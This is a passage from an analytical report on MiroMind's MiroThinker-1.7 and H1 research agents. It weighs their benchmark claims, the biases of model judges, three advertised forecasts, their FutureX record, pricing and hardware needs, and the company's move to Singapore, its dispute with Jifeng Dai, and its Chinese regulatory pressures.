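*MiroEval* is a MiroMind paper with co-authors from two universities in Singapore. Wang and colleagues wrote *DeepResearchEval* at a laboratory of Shanda Group, the company through which MiroMind's founder became known. Five *DeepResearchEval* authors, including Lidong Bing and Lei Wang, also appear on *MiroEval* as MiroMind staff. They built the fact-checker for both tests on MiroFlow, MiroMind's software for running agents. DeepResearchEval's original comparison covered nine commercial products and no MiroThinker model, which supports its neutrality.

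Both teams tested whether their rankings depend on the judge. In *DeepResearchEval*, GPT-5 gave much lower quality scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro but put seven of the nine systems in the same position. The *MiroEval* team replaced its OpenAI judges with Gemini models for six systems on the text-only tasks. Overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, but the order stayed the same, and H1 still led OpenAI by 0.8 points. Rewording the judge's prompt also left the ranking of four systems unchanged.

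The MiroEval team also regraded four systems' reports on the attachment tasks. H1 led OpenAI in all three runs, by 3.9 to 5.1 points. These runs measure how consistent the judges are, but not how much the scores would change if the agents wrote new reports or the test had different tasks.

In a small study, five volunteers ranked ten systems on five tasks, using both the reports and the records of the research. They put H1 first, with an average rank of 1.8, followed by OpenAI Deep Research at 2.5 and MiroThinker-1.7 at 2.8. The team reports a Kendall's τ of 0.91 between the human ranking and MiroEval's. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. But the published ranks disagree on 3 of 45 pairs, which gives (42 − 3) / 45, or 0.87.

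Agreement is strong either way, which is good evidence that these three systems were better than the other seven, but five tasks are too few to settle the order among the three. The team doesn't say how it recruited the volunteers or whether it hid which system wrote each report. In a larger check, three annotators approved 92% of a sample of tasks, but they didn't check the grades.

### Biases of model judges

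Model judges tend to prefer longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their choices with those of human graders. When the humans called two responses equal and the judge did not, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Without a length bias, the figure should be near 50%. The effect varied between judges, and two small ones favoured long responses slightly less than people did.

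Length doesn't explain H1's high rank in MiroEval. On text-only tasks, its reports were about 16% longer than OpenAI's, but Gemini's were more than twice as long as H1's, and Kimi's were three times as long. On tasks with attachments, where H1 had its largest lead, its reports were shorter than OpenAI's. A bias toward longer reports may have helped Kimi, which had the longest reports and the second-highest quality score but poor factuality.

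The order in which a judge sees two answers can also change its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that this bias also affects judgements of long texts and varies greatly between models. DeepResearchEval and MiroEval avoid this bias because their judges score each report separately.

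Self-preference is harder to avoid. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in recent judges that handle images as well as text. MiroEval's main judges come from OpenAI, so this bias would probably help OpenAI Deep Research and hurt H1. H1's lead on text-only tasks was the same with Gemini judges, which suggests the effect was small.

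A judge model may also favour models related to it, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls "preference leakage". Version 1.0 was trained partly on an OpenAI model's output. If 1.7 was too, OpenAI judge models might give it higher scores for a style it learned from that output.

MiroMind's staff decided where MiroEval's tasks came from and made process a third of the score, and changing the judge can't correct for those choices. An outside group could address this by writing its own tasks and having specialists grade the reports without seeing the systems' names.

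### Three successful forecasts

The launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, presents three correct predictions. On 10 February 2026, the agent predicted that gold would cost $5,185 an ounce on 25 February. It started from a price of about $5,040 and argued that interest rates, confidence in the dollar and geopolitical risk all favoured a higher price. MiroMind lists three prices for 25 February and advertises an error of 0.08%, based on Fortune's price.

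| Source | Price | Error of the forecast | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | $5,181.00 | $4.00 (0.08%) | $141.00 (2.7%) |
| 150 Currency | $5,185.89 | $0.89 (0.02%) | $145.89 (2.8%) |
| CME futures settlement | $5,206.40 | $21.40 (0.41%) | $166.40 (3.2%) |

The forecast was much better than assuming the price would stay the same. MiroMind also didn't choose the price quote that would have made the error smallest. The error is larger when measured against the futures contract, but that isn't a strong objection because the question asked about spot gold, which is a different product. However, the three prices span $25, so an error of $4 suggests more precision than the outcome had.

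An ordinary forecaster can also come very close by chance. If an agent's gold forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200, about 1 in 63 will land within $4 of the actual price. If MiroMind made several dozen such forecasts and published the best, readers would expect a result like this one.

On 6 January, the agent picked the Seattle Seahawks to win the Super Bowl, which they did on 8 February. It cited betting odds of +350 to +400, which MiroMind converts to a chance of roughly 20–25%. It also noted that Seattle had won 14 of its 17 games and was the top seed in its conference. The pick was reasonable, but the bookmakers had already factored in Seattle's record and seeding.

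Two days later, the agent named Kendrick Lamar as the artist most likely to dominate the Grammy Awards. Lamar had the most nominations, with nine, and won five awards. Anyone who picked the most-nominated artist would have been right too. The question also did not define "dominate", so different outcomes could count as a success.

None of the three forecasts can count as a demonstrated success for H1, because MiroMind credits them all to "MiroThinker" without a version number. The sports and music predictions came about two months before the release of 1.7 and H1 and within three days of the release of 1.5, so 1.5 or an unreleased model may have produced them. The gold forecast came a month before the release of 1.7 and H1, so its source is also uncertain.

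Another of MiroMind's forecasts, *Will no company have an AI model hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena*, analyses a question about a public ranking of AI models. The launch post doesn't say how many forecasts the company made or how it chose these three. Without knowing how many forecasts failed, readers can't work out a success rate.

### Scoring many forecasts

A scoring rule gives credit for the right probability, not only for picking the winner. The most common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

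Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and aᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters make the same picks, one team a year for four years, and one of the picks wins. If the first gave every pick a 100% chance, that forecaster scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.75. If the second gave every pick a 25% chance, that forecaster scores (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4, or about 0.19. Both could advertise the same correct pick, but the second forecaster's probabilities were far more useful.

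A score based on few forecasts is also less certain. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports a Brier score of 0.112 for its best agent on 2,015 yes-or-no questions, with an error range of 0.103 to 0.120. If results varied as much from question to question, the error range for three forecasts would extend about 0.22 on either side of the score. That is almost as large as the difference between a perfect forecaster, who scores 0, and one who always answers 50%, who scores 0.25.

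A correct forecast is also weak evidence that an agent reasoned well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced agents to answer 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Attempts with reasoning errors reached the correct outcome about as often as those without. The accurate gold price forecast therefore doesn't confirm the three-factor argument behind it.

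### MiroMind's record on FutureX

MiroMind has a better forecasting record on FutureX, a live test introduced by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025). Agents answer questions about coming events, and the organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known. No agent can find the answers online beforehand, and a company can't hide the questions its agent got wrong.

In a September 2025 press release, MiroMind announced that MiroFlow had risen from sixth place in August to first, but didn't name the language model it was using. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the winning version ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and led the ranking for two weeks. With MiroMind's own MiroThinker model, MiroFlow stayed in the top five. First place was thus a success for MiroMind's software, and the top-five result is the relevant one for its models. Both results came six months before H1.

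MiroFlow was still competitive in March 2026. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) presents a rival system, Milkyway, and compares it with several others on one week of FutureX questions. The hardest level, open-ended questions about volatile events, makes up 40% of the overall score. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists overall scores of 60.9 for Milkyway, 57.5 for MiroFlow and 48.1 for the next system. MiroFlow had the highest score on the hardest level, 46.8 to Milkyway's 45.9. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4, so these results again don't measure MiroThinker's performance.

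Chai and colleagues more recently tested agents on FutureX questions from the first three weeks of September 2026, but their main results include no MiroMind system. Kimi-K2.6 came first on both measures they report, with exact answers to 84.7% of the questions. No FutureX score for MiroThinker-1.7 or H1 has turned up, so how well either model forecasts remains unknown.

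## The company and access to the models

Anyone can download MiroThinker-1.7 and 1.7-mini, which scored 74.0% and 67.9% on BrowseComp. H1, the system behind the headline scores, is neither among the seven models MiroMind has published on Hugging Face nor on the company's price list for developers. Of the three, only the two 1.7 models are therefore confirmed to be available, and MiroMind's public online service runs them under tighter limits than they had in the tests.

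### Ways to use the models

The online service stops each query after 100 tool calls, which MiroMind says keeps it fast and stable. A typical BrowseComp question takes more than 200 calls, and the model card says the service isn't meant for that test. Trying difficult questions on the service therefore doesn't confirm or disprove MiroMind's scores.

MiroMind also launched apps for iPhone, Android and the web on 4 March 2026, a week before 1.7. In the announcement, MiroMind says the system checks each intermediate conclusion before it continues, "eliminating the compounding errors" of other AI. That sounds like H1's local verifier, but MiroMind doesn't name the model there, so users can't tell whether they are getting H1. "Eliminating" is also too strong, since H1 missed nearly 12% of BrowseComp questions even with its largest computing budget.

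Whether someone can run an open model at home or in an office depends mostly on memory. Different tokens use different parts of mini, so the machine has to hold all its parameters, not just the few active at any moment. Hugging Face lists 31 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, which comes to 62 GB. A single 80 GB data-centre accelerator can hold the weights, with 18 GB left for the text the model is processing. MiroMind's example commands spread mini over eight accelerators, which is well above the minimum and leaves plenty of space for long searches.

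The full 1.7's weights take up about 470 GB, which requires at least six 80 GB accelerators and in practice a server with eight. Other developers have published 12 compressed versions of mini that store each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, mini's weights would take up about 16 GB, small enough for a good gaming graphics card. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the published scores may not apply to these versions.

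| | 1.7-mini | 1.7 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | open | open | closed |
| Memory for weights at 16 bits | 62 GB | 470 GB | – |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 16 GB | 118 GB | – |
| API price per million input tokens | $1.25 | $4 | not listed |
| API price per million output tokens | $10 | $25 | not listed |

Besides the weights, a research agent needs tools to search the web and read pages. The tools MiroMind recommends rely on outside services, such as Serper for Google results. An organization that runs MiroThinker on its own machines for privacy would still send its search queries to outside companies unless it replaced these tools with its own.

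Developers who don't want to run the models themselves can pay to use them through MiroMind's API, which lets other software send requests to the agent. The prices in the table come from MiroMind's *Pricing & Billing*, which also lists a fee of $0.05 for each page the agent fetches. Searches that only return links are free, as is running code. New users get trial credits, and MiroMind doesn't charge for tasks that fail because of a fault in the service.

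Page fees can exceed the cost of the model's tokens. Suppose a task uses 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens and fetches 60 pages. With mini, it costs $1.25 for input, $0.50 for output and $3.00 for pages, or $4.75 in total. With 1.7, it costs $4.00, $1.25 and $3.00, or $8.25. Mini's tokens cost two-thirds less, but the page fees are the same, so the whole task costs only 42% less.

These prices weaken the case for MiroThinker as a low-cost option, at least through the API. Its larger model costs 60% more per input token and 67% more per output token than GPT-5.4 did in March. If a BrowseComp question took 100 page fetches, the page fees alone would be $5, more than twice the $2.03 that Neurohive reported as Kimi K3's total cost per question. At that rate, one run of the full test would cost over $6,300 in page fees, which gives outsiders another reason not to repeat it.

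Few other companies offer the models. In May, Hugging Face listed no provider hosting mini. modelcompare.dev's *MiroThinker 1.7 Deep Research Mini* lists one reseller, NanoGPT, which uses the same model name and token prices as MiroMind. NanoGPT probably passes requests to MiroMind's API, in which case it could no longer offer the model if MiroMind closed the API.

Downloads were modest too. In late May, Hugging Face counted about 880 downloads of mini over the previous month and 740 of 1.7, compared with nearly 2,200 for the 30-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker 1.5.

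As of early December 2026, MiroMind appears not to have released a later MiroThinker model. Its GitHub page still listed 1.7 as the latest version in late July. Versions 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7 came out about two months apart, but almost nine months have passed since 1.7. MiroMind hasn't explained the gap, which began during a difficult year for the company.

### The move to Singapore

MiroMind belongs to Shanda Group, Tianqiao Chen's investment firm. Chen took Shanda public in New York in 2004 and private again in 2012. He has lived abroad for 16 years, first in Singapore and then in California. Much of MiroMind's early work had close ties to China, where its best-known scientist, Jifeng Dai, is an associate professor at Tsinghua University.

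On 18 January 2026, Shanda divided the work so that MiroMind would do only basic AI research, in Singapore, and separate Shanda subsidiaries would develop applications for regional markets, according to MiroMind's *Strategic Realignment and Compliance Standards* (2026). tech360.tv's *Shanda Group's MiroMind Shifts AI Research to Singapore*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, adds that MiroMind asked some employees in Shanghai to move to Singapore if they wanted to continue doing basic research.

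MiroMind was moving researchers to Singapore just as Chinese regulators began to examine Manus, another maker of AI agents with Chinese roots. Manus had moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. However, nobody had announced a plan to sell MiroMind to an American firm.

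The company's stated location soon changed again. In the January statement, MiroMind is "Singapore-headquartered". By March it gave its headquarters as Redwood City.

### The dispute with Jifeng Dai

The January statement also ended Dai's role, which it described as "Technical Advisor". Earlier accounts gave him a much larger role. *Entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao and Tsinghua AI Expert Launch Open-Source AGI Startup* (2025), published in August by Chen's own research institute, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, describes Chen and Dai launching MiroMind's first research agent together, with the team working under Dai's direction. A month later, zhangxinyue called Dai a co-founder. Dai worked with Chen through an affiliated company, so he may never have held a formal post at MiroMind itself, but "advisor" doesn't fit those descriptions of his work.

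Dai told the Washington Post that MiroMind had tried to force him to relocate overseas and that this led to his departure. Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus* reports that Chen denied this and that Dai declined to comment further.

MiroMind gave its version in an internal notice that reporters obtained on 24 April. According to GMT8 Press' *Dispute over equity consideration?* (2026), MiroMind accuses Dai in the notice of a "business integrity breach" and of making false statements. It says Dai proposed to resign on 15 January and offered 15% of the shares in a new company in exchange for the legal right to use MiroMind's intellectual property and permission to take the main members of its core team in China with him. Dai had not publicly answered the notice when GMT8 Press published its article, and no later reply has turned up.

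Both accounts could be partly true. Dai might have proposed those terms because he didn't want to move abroad, and the request to staff in Shanghai makes it plausible that relocation came up. But the request doesn't show that anyone was forced to move, and an offer of shares doesn't show that anyone broke an agreement. No signed contract or court ruling has turned up to settle either point.

### New scientists and a warning from Beijing

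On 12 March, a day after releasing 1.7, MiroMind (2026) announced three senior hires. Simon Shaolei Du, an associate professor at the University of Washington who had worked at Elon Musk's xAI, would lead the training of reasoning models. Bo An, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, would lead work on the software that runs the agents. Kaiyu Yang came from Meta's AI research group to lead a new laboratory for verifiable AI.

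Because the announcement came so late, the three aren't an obvious explanation for 1.7 or H1, although they may have started work before it. Yang's field also differs from what H1 does. His laboratory aims at guarantees of correctness that a machine can check, such as those for a mathematical proof or some properties of a program. H1's verifiers assess evidence from web pages, and no proof checker can establish that a web page is accurate. MiroMind uses "verifiable" for both, but progress in one shouldn't count as progress in the other.

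Chinese officials contacted Chen's team the same month. Chen told Bloomberg that they had cautioned against unilaterally transferring technology out of the country, and that he had resolved the matter by describing how he would separate the businesses. The Washington Post's sources described a firmer message, and the paper's headline, as reproduced by Ben's Bites, stated that the authorities had "ordered" MiroMind not to send talent and research out of China. Neither report includes the text of the officials' message, so it isn't clear whether they were advising MiroMind or ordering it.

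On 27 April China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the reversal of the Manus sale. Meta maintained that the deal was legal. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist in Singapore, interprets the decision as a sign that Beijing looks beyond a company's legal address to where its technology was developed, who controls it and where its researchers go. In *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, Kam (2026) argues that an AI company's sensitive asset is its capacity for research, and names MiroMind as a second example after Manus.

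### Separating the Chinese and American businesses

Chen responded by separating MiroMind's Chinese and American businesses with what he calls firewalls. The company now prohibits them from sharing information or code across the border, keeps the movement of people, data and assets to a minimum, and handles each region's business locally. Chen told Bloomberg that this could feel like "cutting off our own limbs" but called it a necessary compromise. He had described the plan before the Manus order, and a day after the order he said he was going ahead.

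Firewalls address Beijing's worry about future transfers of people and know-how, but they can't change where MiroMind's earlier work took place, which Kam lists among the regulators' concerns. Control could also become a problem if American investors bought a large share of the company. For now, the money comes from Chen, who has put $100 million into MiroMind as part of a $2 billion commitment by Shanda to AI for discovery.

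MiroMind told Bloomberg that it would first seek outside investors in the second half of 2026, as it approached meaningful revenue from asset managers and energy infrastructure companies. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Beijing was considering requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that ByteDance and Moonshot AI had already received warnings. It is unclear whether such rules would cover MiroMind, which has headquarters in California and researchers in Singapore, but the Manus order makes it risky to assume that they wouldn't.

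MiroMind told some users by email that MiroThinker would stop operating in regions including mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau from 12 May because of "business adjustments". OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services* reports that the company offered refunds and a way to export data, but gave no date for a return. The withdrawal is consistent with the separation of the businesses, but MiroMind didn't say that regulators had required it.

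Manus's users fared worse in one respect, because the break-up of the sale affected all of them. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* reports that Meta didn't contest the order and that users had until 24 August to save their work.

### What open weights preserve

A user in Shanghai who had downloaded MiroThinker-1.7 could keep running it after 12 May. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so deleting the files from Hugging Face would not end the right to use, modify or share existing copies. The agent software is also public. Even if MiroMind closed, a laboratory with the same weights, software and settings could try to reproduce the 74.0% score, although the live web would have changed.

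If MiroMind shut down its apps and API, customers could still run the openly released models, but they would have to provide their own accelerators and search services, and nobody would be obliged to fix faults or train a successor. H1 has not been openly released, so if MiroMind withdrew it, no one outside the company could check its 88.2% score.

Open weights may also matter inside the company. The firewalls stop the two businesses from exchanging private code, but developers in either country can use what MiroMind has already published. That doesn't apply to H1's verifiers or the unpublished training data, and MiroMind hasn't said which business holds them. H1 could be harder to improve if the people who built parts of it now work on opposite sides of the border or have left.

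The number of people who have left isn't public. In April, MiroMind had more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle, according to Bloomberg. It was still planning to raise outside funding then, and no completed round has turned up since.
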